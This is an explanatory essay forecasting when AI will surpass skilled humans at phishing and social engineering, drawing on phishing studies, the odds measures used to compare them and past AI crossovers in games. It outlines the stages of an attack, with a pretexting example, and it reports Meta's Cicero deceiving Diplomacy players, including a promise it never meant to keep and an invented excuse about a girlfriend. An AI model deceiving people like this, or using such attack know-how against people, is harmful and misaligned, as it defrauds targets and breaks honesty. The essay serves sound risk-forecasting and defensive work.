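# When will AI overtake skilled humans at offensive social engineering?

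## What would it mean for AI to overtake skilled social engineers?

Social engineering means deceiving or manipulating people into doing something against their interest, such as revealing a password or sending money. It bypasses technical defences, because an attacker who can persuade an employee to reveal a password does not need to break the software that checks it. The broadest definition in the security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers gaining a person's trust to extract sensitive information, get unauthorised access or commit fraud.

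The best-known form is phishing, which uses deceptive messages, usually email, to try to make the recipient click, reveal information or pay. In most of the definitions in NIST's *phishing* entry, the sender poses as a legitimate business or a trustworthy person. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors each message to one recipient. Vishing, short for "voice phishing", is social engineering by phone call. CISA's *Phishing* (2021), a public information card from the US cybersecurity agency, adds smishing (by text message) and whaling (aimed at high-profile people). In some frauds, the attacker fakes a friendship or romance for weeks or months before asking for anything.

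Some people do social engineering legally. A red team is a group of professionals hired by an organisation to attack it and so test its defences; NIST's *red team* entry describes them as imitating what a real adversary could do. Many organisations also send their own staff harmless phishing messages and record the click rate, the share of recipients who click the link. Most of what researchers know about success rates comes from such exercises. Red teamers are the obvious skilled humans to compare AI with, because working fraudsters rarely take part in studies.

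### The stages of an attack

The former hacker Kevin Mitnick divided an attack into four phases: researching the target, building rapport and trust, exploiting that trust, and using what it yields. Mouton, Malan and colleagues (2014) found this too loose and added more detailed steps in *Social Engineering Attack Framework*. In their version, the attacker first chooses a goal and the person best placed to help reach it, then gathers information and checks whether it is enough. The attacker then prepares, often by developing a pretext, which is the false identity and story that make a request seem legitimate. After that, the attacker makes contact, builds the relationship, makes the request, and tries to leave the target feeling that nothing odd has happened. If the result falls short, the attacker goes back to gathering information.

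Mouton and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants to get onto an office network. The attacker learns that a certain help-desk worker knows the wireless password, poses as an old acquaintance from school, chats, and asks to use the network to send an email. The worker hands over the password. In their account, the social engineering ends there, because logging in with the password involves no human target.

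They also distinguish one-way contact, where the attacker sends something and the target either acts or doesn't, from two-way contact, where the target answers and the attacker has to respond. A typical phishing email combines contact, trust-building and the request in a single one-way message. A phone call spreads them over a conversation in which the target can ask awkward questions. Skill at research and writing may be most of what an attacker needs for email, but a much smaller part of what they need on the phone.

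### Four choices that fix a crossover

A crossover is the point at which AI starts to outperform a specific group of humans on a specific measure. We can't date a crossover without specifying the task, the group, the measure and the resources each side may use.

How well a pretext works depends on the channel used to deliver it. Omer and Pöhn (2026), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, showed 12 people the same five pretexts in five formats and asked whether they would respond. They said yes to 53.3% of the spear-phishing emails and 6.6% of the voice messages. These figures deserve little weight because the study was tiny, participants only stated an intention, and the voice messages were recordings rather than live calls. But several participants objected to the channel itself, saying that such a request should have come by email. An AI system that beats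 professionals at email might still lose to them at calls, or the reverse.

The answer also depends on which humans AI is compared with. The human performance range, from a beginner to the best human at a task, may be wide, and AI can pass a lay person years before it passes a trained novice, a working professional or the best practitioner alive. A study that compares AI with students who wrote a phishing email for course credit tests for a different milestone from one that hires a red team. Even a study with professionals samples only a few of them, on a particular day, with whatever motivation the researchers could provide.

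Studies also define success differently, as a click, a disclosed password, a payment, points in a contest, or a change of attitude in a persuasion experiment. The ranking of two attackers may depend on which measure is used, since the one who writes better subject lines may be worse at keeping a doubtful target talking.

Whether AI has overtaken humans also depends on how much time, money and how many attempts each side gets. In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) took about 34 minutes per target to do the research and writing by hand, while their fully automated AI tool cost about four cents per email. Scoring per message ignores that difference, but AI may win easily if the contest is scored per hour or per dollar. The number of attempts also affects the result. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training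 in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation who received one test message a month. In the first month 9.7% of them clicked, and after eight months 56% had clicked at least once, so an attacker who can keep trying looks far more capable than one who gets a single attempt.

### Why a click is a weak measure

Many studies measure only clicks because they are easy to record. In some attacks a click is enough, because the linked page delivers malicious software. In many others the target still has to type in a password or approve a payment, and most people who click don't do so. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192,840 test emails that a large research university sent to its faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.47% of them. In campaigns that also recorded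 whether people submitted their credentials, 2.99% did. The two figures cover different sets of campaigns, so they can be compared only roughly, but about one click in four seems to have led to a disclosure.

An attacker who steals a password still has to turn it into money. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimates in the literature of how often a phishing click leads to revenue. They instead used figures from legitimate marketing, which range from 0.6% to 7.9% depending on the industry, with a median of 2.35%. The estimates for the step that matters most to a thief therefore span a thirteenfold range.

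Click counts also leave out how often recipients report an email. Recipients reported 5.62% of the university's test emails as suspicious, and in a real attack an early report can let the security team warn everyone else. A campaign that draws more clicks could therefore be less effective if it also draws more reports. Some clicks are also automated. Ho and colleagues had to discard visits from Microsoft's automated systems, which had followed links during two of the early months.

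### How much depends on the targets

A success rate depends on the attacker, the message and the people targeted. *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting* (Dameff, 2025), a talk by one of the healthcare study's researchers, states: "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" In that study, 1.82% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, and 30.80% clicked on one about vacation policy.

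Training also lowers the rate, though researchers disagree about how much. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of training or to none, and the trained groups' click rates were only 1.7 percentage points lower on average. The difference was larger for one message about a compromised login, which 3.44% of untrained employees clicked, compared with roughly 1.1% of trained employees. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect from mandatory training of more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies, where successful attacks halved within six months. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and the templates' success rates ranged from zero to 36%, so part of the fall could be due to weaker messages later in the study. The randomised result is the safer guide to what ordinary training achieves, but it doesn't show whether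 mandatory training works better.

Click rates from different workplaces aren't a fair comparison of AI and human attackers. If an AI system gets 10% of one firm's staff to click and a red team gets 20% at another, we can't tell which attacker was better. A fair test has both target the same population over the same period and randomly assigns each person to receive either the AI's message or the red team's.

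### The log odds ratio

Even fair tests are hard to compare, because humans may succeed 2% of the time in one and 60% in another. The log odds ratio puts the results on a common scale. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio of AI's odds of success to humans' odds, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

Suppose AI deceives 20% of its targets and a human expert deceives 25%. The odds of success are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 for AI and 0.25/0.75 = 0.333 for the human. The ratio of AI's odds to the human's is 0.75, and its natural logarithm is about −0.29. Zero would mean parity, and a positive number would mean that AI leads. Taking the logarithm makes leads and deficits symmetrical. If AI had double the human's odds, the result would be +0.69, and if it had half, −0.69. Medical statisticians also normally use logarithms for ratio measures (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023,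 *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*).

The obvious alternative is to say that one side is so many percent more effective. *What’s the Risk*, a guide to these measures for medical readers, illustrates the trouble with that. A rate of 0.2% against 0.1% and a rate of 90% against 45% are both "twice the risk", although the gap is a tenth of a percentage point in one case and 45 points in the other. On the log odds scale they come out at about 0.69 and 2.40. Percentages also run into a ceiling, since nobody can be twice as effective as a human who succeeds 60% of the time. The log odds ratio has no such limit, and one deficit can describe very different situations:

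| Human success rate | AI success rate at a log odds ratio of −0.29 | The same gap as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 25% less effective |
| 25% | 20% | 20% less effective |
| 60% | 53% | 12% less effective |
| 90% | 87% | 3% less effective |

The log odds ratio also has the same size whether one counts successful deception or resistance. In the invented example, AI is "20% less effective" at deceiving people, but its targets are only about 7% more likely to resist. Counting resistance instead of success changes only the sign of the log odds ratio, from −0.29 to +0.29. Training slides from Cochrane, the medical evidence organisation, list this kind of consistency and the lack of a ceiling as reasons to consider odds ratios.

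Researchers dispute whether an odds ratio found in one population carries over to another. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) repeats the argument that an odds ratio can stay constant across widely different base rates, whereas a risk ratio cannot. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) sets out competing views, including the possibility that no measure carries over. Nobody has settled the question for phishing, so it is wise to consider the raw rates as well.

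An odds ratio for a mixed group of targets can be smaller than the odds ratio within each subgroup, a property statisticians call non-collapsibility. Suppose half the targets are wary and half are trusting. The human deceives 10% of the wary targets and 75% of the trusting ones, while AI deceives 25% and 90%. Within each half, AI has three times the human's odds of success. Across all targets, the rates are 42.5% for the human and 57.5% for AI, which gives an odds ratio of only 1.83. Two studies with different mixtures of targets can therefore report different odds ratios, even if AI's advantage within each subgroup is the same and neither study is wrong.

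The estimate of −0.29 is also subject to chance. With 100 targets on each side, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.95 to +0.38, so the data would fit a clear human lead or a modest AI one. With 1,000 on each side, the interval narrows to between −0.50 and −0.08. No formula can work out from clicks alone how many targets would pay, or from a comparison with a weak human team how AI would perform against a strong one.

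### Tests, costs and crime

A crossover in tests happens when AI's success rate passes that of the chosen humans under the chosen rules. A cost crossover happens when AI achieves a result more cheaply than humans, even if each attempt succeeds less often. The cost crossover can come much earlier than the crossover in tests.

In Heiding and colleagues' model, AI can overtake experts on hourly profit well before it matches their click rate. They assume that a successful attack pays $136, that an expert spends 30 minutes on each email and the AI's operator one minute, and that the attacker's time is worth the global average wage of $2.25 an hour. At the median conversion rate for marketing, the expert makes about $1.20 an hour above that wage and the AI's operator about $98. Almost all of this difference comes from the time spent on each email, because the click rates in their experiment were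 nearly equal. On the same assumptions, AI emails with a click rate of only 3 or 4% would earn as much profit per hour as expert emails with a click rate of 54%.

That calculation leaves out the cost of building the tool, which they estimate at about $16,000. Once they include it, AI is the more profitable method for groups of around 5,000 targets, whatever the conversion rate. The model also leaves out the labour of turning a click into money. If a person has to do that part, AI's lead per hour shrinks, perhaps by a lot. Finally, the model assumes that all victims are equally valuable, which suits bulk fraud but not espionage, or an attack like the 2016 spear phishing of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. That attack required access to one particular inbox, and an expert's afternoon was a trivial expense. For targets like that, the comparison still depends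 on AI's success rate relative to the best humans.

Criminal use does not closely follow either crossover. Criminals may take up AI while it is still worse than a skilled human, because they lack the skill themselves or want to write in a language they don't speak. They may also ignore a better tool for years if the old methods still pay. The available figures are limited. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, cite an industry report in which 82.6% of the phishing emails examined showed signs of AI use, and another source that links phishing that used language models to more than $10.3 million in reported losses in 2025. The percentage depends on the accuracy of AI-text detection, and the loss figure includes only cases that were both reported and linked to AI. Neither figure compares AI's success rate with a human's, so they can't be used to date a crossover.

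## How long did machines take to pass human experts at earlier tasks?

Over the past few decades, machines have passed the best humans at a series of tasks that people once treated as tests of intelligence. How long machines took to move through the range of human skill on each task gives a rough idea of how long AI might need to go from clumsy to expert at deceiving people. AI Impacts, a research project on the pace of AI progress, has collected dates for six such tasks. Its overview, *The range of human intelligence*, concludes that moving from low-level to top-level human performance takes machines "on the order of decades".

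| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program plays like a beginner | 2006: a program's rating passes the highest human rating | 49 |
| English draughts | About 1956: a program beats novices | 1994: a program draws six games with the world champion | About 38 |
| Go | Before 1987: programs beat beginners | 2017: a program beats the top-ranked player | More than 30 |
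| StarCraft | 1998: a program can beat a new player | 2018: a program beats a strong professional | About 20 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1996: an algorithm performs just below expert level | 2016: an algorithm matches eight eye doctors | 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012: a program beats untrained people | 2015: a program beats a trained person | 3 |

### Board games and StarCraft

The chess figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The count starts with a program that the roboticist Hans Moravec rated at about 800 on the Elo scale, roughly a beginner's level, though he gave no source for the number. It ends when the program Rybka reached 2902 on a Swedish list of computer ratings, when the human record was 2851. Ending it instead at the better-known 1997 win by IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion Garry Kasparov would shorten the crossing to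 40 years, but one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs took between 30 and 49 years to go from beginner level to beating the best human players. The period ends in 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie. Its start is uncertain because early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. The first Go program dates from 1968, and informed guesses put programs above beginners by 1987.

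The dates for draughts are weaker still. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* takes most of them from Wikipedia, despite finding several discrepancies there. Part of the evidence that Arthur Samuel's program had reached beginner level by 1956 is a story that IBM's share price rose after a demonstration. At the top of the human range, the program Chinook became champion in 1994 because Marion Tinsley, the best player in history, fell ill after six draws and withdrew. Chinook was probably about as good as Tinsley rather than superhuman.

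StarCraft is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) puts the start of the crossing in 1998, based on conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. It puts the end at a 5–0 win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over a professional who finished about 13th in that year's championship circuit, so the period does not extend to beating the best human. AlphaStar also played StarCraft's sequel, whereas the early programs played the original.

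Many observers didn't accept the 2018 result. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) recounts their complaint that AlphaStar won because it controlled the game faster and more accurately than any human could. DeepMind later limited it to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move its view around the map as a person does. Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players* reports that this version outperformed 99.8% of players, which is extremely good but doesn't put it above the best. Social engineering raises the same dispute, since AI may succeed more often in total by making more attempts, while being worse at each one.

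### Reading images

Diabetic retinopathy is eye damage caused by diabetes, which doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (Johnson, 2018) gives the crossing time as about ten years, but the start and end dates on the same page are twenty years apart. The eye doctors in Johnson's comparison caught 82% of cases on average and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. An algorithm from 1996 caught 88.4% and cleared 83.5%, so it missed fewer cases than the doctors but raised about three times as many false alarms. Between 1996 and 2016, other systems tended to do well on one measure and badly on the other. Google's 2016 algorithm caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%, so the crossing took two decades even though machines started close to the top of the human range.

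In the standard test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, a person or program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a picture belongs to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that machines took three years to cross that range, but it bases the range on very few people. Five untrained people, mostly friends of the researchers, got a median of 81% right, and the better of two trained annotators got 94.9%. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project inspired by AI Impacts, treats that 94.9% as average human performance. By its definitions, machines reached beginner level in 2013 and superhuman level in 2017.

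Success on a benchmark also didn't show that a machine was better than humans in practice. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) reported that humans still outperformed object-recognition models in real-world applications. In eye screening, a trial in Thailand found that an AI system could match specialists, but Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* notes that the system rejected 8% to 39% of the images as too poor to grade. A phishing system might likewise beat professionals in a study that supplies tidy profiles of the targets, but do worse when it has to find out who they are.

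### Poker

None of these tasks involves deception, except for feints in StarCraft. Poker is closer to social engineering because players hide their cards and have to bluff. In limit hold'em, a version with fixed bet sizes, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts 18 years from Loki, a better-than-average program in 1997, to Cepheus, which was effectively unbeatable in 2015. But programs took only about ten years to go from better than average to beating professionals. Polaris, which the University of Alberta developed in 2007, was the first to beat a group of professionals by a statistically clear margin.

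No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have, is much harder to compute. In 2015 the program Claudico played professionals to a statistical tie, although the humans won more chips. Its successor, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four specialists in the two-player game over 20 days in January 2017. The professionals shared a $200,000 prize pool, most of it divided by performance. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports that Libratus won by 0.147 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand), a result with about a 1 in 5,000 chance of occurring by luck. It also beat each of the four individually. Going from near-parity to a decisive win took less than two years.

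Pluribus extended this to six-player poker in 2019. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, by Brown and Sandholm, describes an experiment in which one copy of the program played 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million. Pluribus won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, with a standard error of 0.025. In a second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 0.032 big blinds per hand. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for Libratus, and Ferguson's loss could easily have been bad luck.

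Libratus and Pluribus learned mainly by playing against themselves, and both aimed for a balanced strategy that is hard to beat whatever the opponent does, so neither won by reading people. Libratus made almost no attempt to exploit its opponents' mistakes. Overnight, it worked out better replies to the bet sizes they had used most, which closed gaps in its own play. Pluribus didn't adapt to its opponents at all. In two-player poker, a perfectly balanced strategy can't lose on average, so a machine can rely on the human to make mistakes. A social engineer has no such strategy, because the target doesn't have to engage and loses nothing by hanging up. The poker results therefore show that machines can pass experts at bluffing, but not that they can win people's trust.

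### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is the famous case closest to social engineering. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, negotiate in private before each turn, and then move at the same time. Promises aren't binding, so players have to win allies while expecting betrayal. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes Cicero, a system built at Meta. A planning program predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves, and a language model trained on human games wrote messages to fit the plan.

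Cicero played 40 games of Diplomacy in an online league in 2022. Its opponents were not told that it was an AI, and no message during the games suggested that any of them had noticed. It had an average score of 25.8%, against 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and ranked second among the 19 participants who played at least five games. The first Diplomacy program that Bakhtin and colleagues cite dates from 1988, 34 years before Cicero reached the top tenth of players. But earlier programs mostly negotiated in a simplified artificial language, so there is hardly any earlier history to measure for negotiation in ordinary English.

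Cicero won most of its Diplomacy games despite being less persuasive than humans. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 further games in which people recorded their intended moves before negotiating, so the researchers could count how often a player adopted a suggestion that hadn't been part of the plan. Cicero won 20 of the games, but its attempts to persuade humans succeeded 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when humans tried to persuade one another (a log odds ratio of about −0.78).

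In another test, Wongkamjan and colleagues had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another, with only some copies able to send messages. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Most of Cicero's strength seems to have come from its moves, although messages may matter more against humans than against copies of Cicero.

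Some of Cicero's deficit in persuasion may reflect distrust of a known bot, which a fraudster's target wouldn't have. These players knew that at least one opponent was a machine, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from humans. The software that detected persuasion also missed more than a quarter of the cases.

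Cicero isn't a clean test of deception either, because Meta designed it to be largely honest. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes how well that worked, describing a promise that Cicero never intended to keep and an occasion when it explained a ten-minute outage by mentioning a girlfriend. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that humans broke commitments to one another about twice as often as Cicero broke commitments to humans, but roughly half of the breaches their software flagged were false alarms. Cicero could clearly deceive people, but nobody has shown that it did so better than a good human player.

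### Project Debater

IBM's Project Debater had to persuade people through speech alone. In February 2019 it debated Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, before an audience in San Francisco on whether governments should subsidise preschools. Both sides had 15 minutes to prepare, and whoever changed more of the audience's minds would win. Natarajan won, as agreement with the machine's side fell from 79% before the debate to 62% afterwards and disagreement rose from 13% to 30%.

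Project Debater started at a disadvantage because few people were left for it to convert. More of the audience said it had added to their knowledge than said the same of Natarajan. But this was one debate on one topic. About seven years after IBM started the project, its system still trailed a top human on the measure that decided the debate, so a list of tasks where machines have already passed human experts would omit this case.

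Project Debater used speech, as vishing (phone fraud) does, but its audience knew who was speaking and heard an expert argue the other side. A vishing target has neither protection, and has much more at stake than the debate audience, which had nothing to lose by changing its mind. Success in one setting might not carry over to the other.

### When human and machine together beat either alone

For a time in chess, a human working with a computer could beat both the best humans and the best computers. Kasparov launched this format in 1998 with a match against Veselin Topalov in which each player could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mix of people and machines, strong players with ordinary laptops outplayed Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs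 using three computers won the tournament. In his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov attributed their success to how well they directed the machines.

There is no agreed date for when human partners stopped helping chess programs. The programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s a human partner added little or nothing at normal playing speeds. By that estimate, human partners remained useful for fifteen to twenty years after Kasparov's match, and for about a decade after programs alone had passed the highest human rating.

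In a study of ten eye doctors grading 1,796 images for retinopathy, the American Academy of Ophthalmology reported that doctors and AI working together did better than either alone. Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy* reports that general eye doctors with AI assistance only matched the algorithm, while retina specialists with the same assistance began to exceed it. AI assistance also made grading slower.

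If social engineering follows this pattern, the most dangerous attacker will for some years be a skilled human using AI, even after AI alone has passed skilled humans. A test of unaided AI against unaided professionals would not measure what that attacker can do. A novice using AI would perform about as well as the AI alone, still a large gain for the novice. However, the example of the two chess amateurs suggests that the useful skill may be managing the tools rather than traditional social engineering.

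The partnership between humans and AI could be much shorter in bulk phishing than it was in chess, where the result doesn't reflect the expense of a player's time. It is more likely to last in attacks on high-value targets. AI's help may be less useful on a live call than in email, because the caller has only a second or two to consider a suggestion.

### Problems with the list

These crossovers are famous partly because they were easy to measure. Board games have ratings, tournaments and undisputed winners, and AI Impacts' overview acknowledges that most of its best-documented examples are board games. Social engineering has no world ranking, so AI could overtake skilled humans without anyone recording the date, or a vendor could announce a crossover based on one favourable test.

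The selection of tasks also distorts the durations, in both directions. A list of finished crossings leaves out tasks where machines are still behind, such as physical manipulation, at which robots remained slow and fumbling according to AI Impacts' overview. This makes crossings look shorter than they are. But researchers choose grand challenges because they have been hard to solve, and pay less attention to tasks such as arithmetic, where machines passed people almost as soon as engineers tried, which makes crossings look longer. It isn't clear which effect is bigger.

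The start date depends on when somebody first made an attempt. Chess programs appeared almost as soon as there were computers to run them, so the 49 years for chess include decades of waiting for faster machines. ImageNet's three years begin only after at least 14 years of work on image classification. DeepMind's AlphaZero passed the best humans at chess and Go within hours of starting to play itself, but the discussion post *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum* does not count this as a fast crossing, because the first weak programs were decades old. Both ways of counting are legitimate, since counting from the first programs measures how long a field took to find a method, and counting from the start of AlphaZero's training measures how quickly a system improves once the method exists.

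A machine's lead over human experts may not be permanent. Brown and Sandholm note that humans learned to beat the StarCraft II program and a program for the team game Dota 2 after gaining experience against them. People who receive AI phishing can learn too, but most get much less practice than a professional gamer.

The biggest difference between these machines and general-purpose language models is that almost all of the machines were built for one task. Engineers spent years on a chess program that could do nothing else. A language model can write a plausible phishing email without having been built for phishing, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. It therefore skips most of the progress from beginner to competent, which took up much of the time in chess and Go.

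The remaining progress may not be quick. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that ordinary language-model training would have taught Cicero to imitate human negotiators rather than outperform them, so they added a planner. Retinopathy algorithms also started near expert level, and they took twenty years to pass experts.

### What range is fair?

For a system that already writes competently, the useful comparison is how long earlier systems took to cross the upper part of the human skill range. No-limit poker, ImageNet and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* were among the quickest cases, at two or three years. AI Impacts estimates that IBM's Watson took that long to go from the level of a weaker *Jeopardy!* champion to beating the best. Limit poker took between ten and 18 years from above-average play, depending on the end point, and diagnosing retinopathy took 20.

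Judging by these earlier tasks, machines may take two to twenty years to go from competent to better than professionals. If we count from about 2022, when chatbots that could write a passable phishing email became widely available, that gives a date between 2024 and 2042. The 49 years for chess, which would put the date in the 2070s, is a poor guide because it includes the beginner stage and the era of very slow computers.

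The shorter half of the range seems more likely for email, because most of the work is writing, a language model's main skill, and attackers can measure the results. For conversation, the two most similar cases give less reason to expect AI to pass experts quickly. Cicero won its games but persuaded people about half as often as humans did, and Project Debater lost. But both systems are much weaker than current models, so they don't show that AI is still behind at persuasion.

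## Why do some crossovers look sudden and others gradual?

The same crossover can look like one dramatic event or like decades of slow improvement. Steady progress looks like a leap when a test records only wins and losses, when years pass between tests, or when the best humans are so close to the good ones that a machine passes them all quickly. A new method or a burst of investment can also produce a real jump. The difference matters for forecasting because only a real jump breaks the earlier trend.

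### Steady progress and win-or-lose results

Chess ratings show how a steady trend can look abrupt. In the Elo system, a player's expected score depends only on d, the player's rating lead over the opponent:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Two players with equal ratings each expect to score 50% of the available points, and a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent expects to score 76%. The rating scale is the log odds scale in different units, and every 100 rating points add about 0.58 to the natural logarithm of the odds.

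Chess programs rose from about 800 points to about 2,850 in 49 years, an average of 42 points a year. The table shows how the best program would do against a human of fixed strength if it improved at that rate, and if it improved by 400 points a year.

| Program's rating lead | Expected score | Time from parity at 42 points a year | Time from parity at 400 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −800 | 1% | 19 years before | 2 years before |
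| −400 | 9% | 9.5 years before | 1 year before |
| −200 | 24% | 4.8 years before | 6 months before |
| 0 | 50% | – | – |
| +200 | 76% | 4.8 years after | 6 months after |
| +400 | 91% | 9.5 years after | 1 year after |
| +800 | 99% | 19 years after | 2 years after |

At chess's average pace, a program takes about 9.5 years to go from a 24% to a 76% expected score. At 400 rating points a year, it takes one year. The rating rises in a straight line in both cases, but the score rises fastest near parity. At chess's pace, a program 800 points behind gains about a quarter of a percentage point in a year, while a program at parity gains about six percentage points. Spectators therefore see almost no change for a long time, and then a rapid rise.

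Counting matches instead of games makes the rise steeper. Suppose a match has 21 games and no draws. A program that wins 40% of its games wins only 17% of such matches, and one that wins 60% of its games wins 83%. At 42 rating points a year, a program would make that improvement in a little over three years. Going from a 17% to an 83% chance of winning a single game would take about 13 years. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general rule that if a test reports only how often an underlying score exceeds some threshold, the result can change sharply even when the score changes smoothly.

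Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 made headlines, but it was part of a long trend. The machine had lost to him in 1996, and IBM upgraded it heavily before it won the rematch 3½–2½. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a lead of only 58 points, or less than a year and a half of average progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump worth ten years of progress in the best programs' ratings between 1984 and 2018. A program's rating first passed the human record nine years after the rematch. That is about as long as the period in which, by the Elo formula, either side can plausibly win.

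### The gap between good and best

The length of a crossover also depends on how far apart the humans are in skill. AI Impacts puts typical chess ratings at 1,500 for an average player and 2,200 for a professional, and the highest human rating at 2,882. A program gaining 42 points a year needs about 16 years to get from professional level to that record. The world's top ten players, though, are usually within roughly 100 points of one another, so the same program would pass all ten in two or three years.

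In Go, professionals are even closer together in strength. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, plots the results of public matches between programs and people. It assumes that one professional grade is worth a third of a handicap stone (weaker players receive extra stones at the start). On that scale, all nine professional grades fit into less than three stones, out of about 38 between a complete beginner and the top. A program that gained the same number of stones every year would spend only about 7% of its climb among professionals, so its arrival would look sudden to people who follow only professional Go.

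Nobody has a comparable scale for measuring the skill of social engineers. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* doubts that there is a single threshold at which AI begins to compete with humans, but adds that evidence that human ability spans a very narrow range would change this view. If the best fraudsters are only slightly more convincing than ordinary professionals, AI could pass both groups within one or two model releases.

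### Real jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for discontinuities in the history of technology, which it defines as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would suggest. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a record stands at 600 units, has been growing by two units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. A hundred years of progress has then happened in five, which makes a discontinuity of 95 years. The investigation counted discontinuities of at least ten years, called those of at least a hundred years "large", and called those that clearly broke from a well-established trend "robust".

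Researchers examined 38 technological trends in 21 areas and found 88 discontinuities in 20 of the trends. These came from 63 events, ten of which produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of sending a short message about 2,000 years ahead of its trend, and nuclear weapons put explosive energy per unit of weight about 7,000 years ahead. About a third of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity, but the researchers had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower.

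Some jumps happened because steady progress crossed a threshold. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of aeroplanes, which got faster for 16 years without affecting the transatlantic speed record because none could fly far enough. When their range reached about 1,600 miles in 1919, all the earlier gains in speed counted at once, and the record jumped by about 350 years of progress. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, depended on newly discovered physics and a project that cost around $23 billion in 2018 money.

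Grace also noticed that jumps tend to come with faster growth. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a real jump in AI's ability to deceive people would be a reason to expect further rapid gains.

Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess and image recognition, contained a discontinuity of ten years. AlexNet, which set off the deep learning boom by winning the 2012 ImageNet contest, was only a few years ahead of the trend, and that trend was very short. Two cases are too few to show that AI progress is generally smooth.

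AlphaGo is a stronger candidate for a jump. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on a full-size board without a handicap. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016, and Ke Jie in May 2017. Grace recounts that by October 2017 DeepMind had a version that won 89 of 100 games against the one that beat Ke Jie. That implies a lead of about 360 Elo points, or almost nine years of progress at chess's average pace, although games between related programs can exaggerate such leads. After the Fan Hui match, one expert quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2016) considered AlphaGo a bigger advance in AI than Deep Blue, but noted that only Deep Blue had by then beaten the best human.

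Much of AlphaGo's lead over earlier Go programs came from computing power. According to computer-go.info, programs at an event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, whereas AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui. In DeepMind's own tests, extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to more than 3,000, roughly the distance from a strong amateur to a top professional. Go programs had also been improving before AlphaGo. A search method introduced in 2006 let them make good use of more processors, and programmers began adding neural networks in late 2014. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman play in about four years, which was a year or two early.

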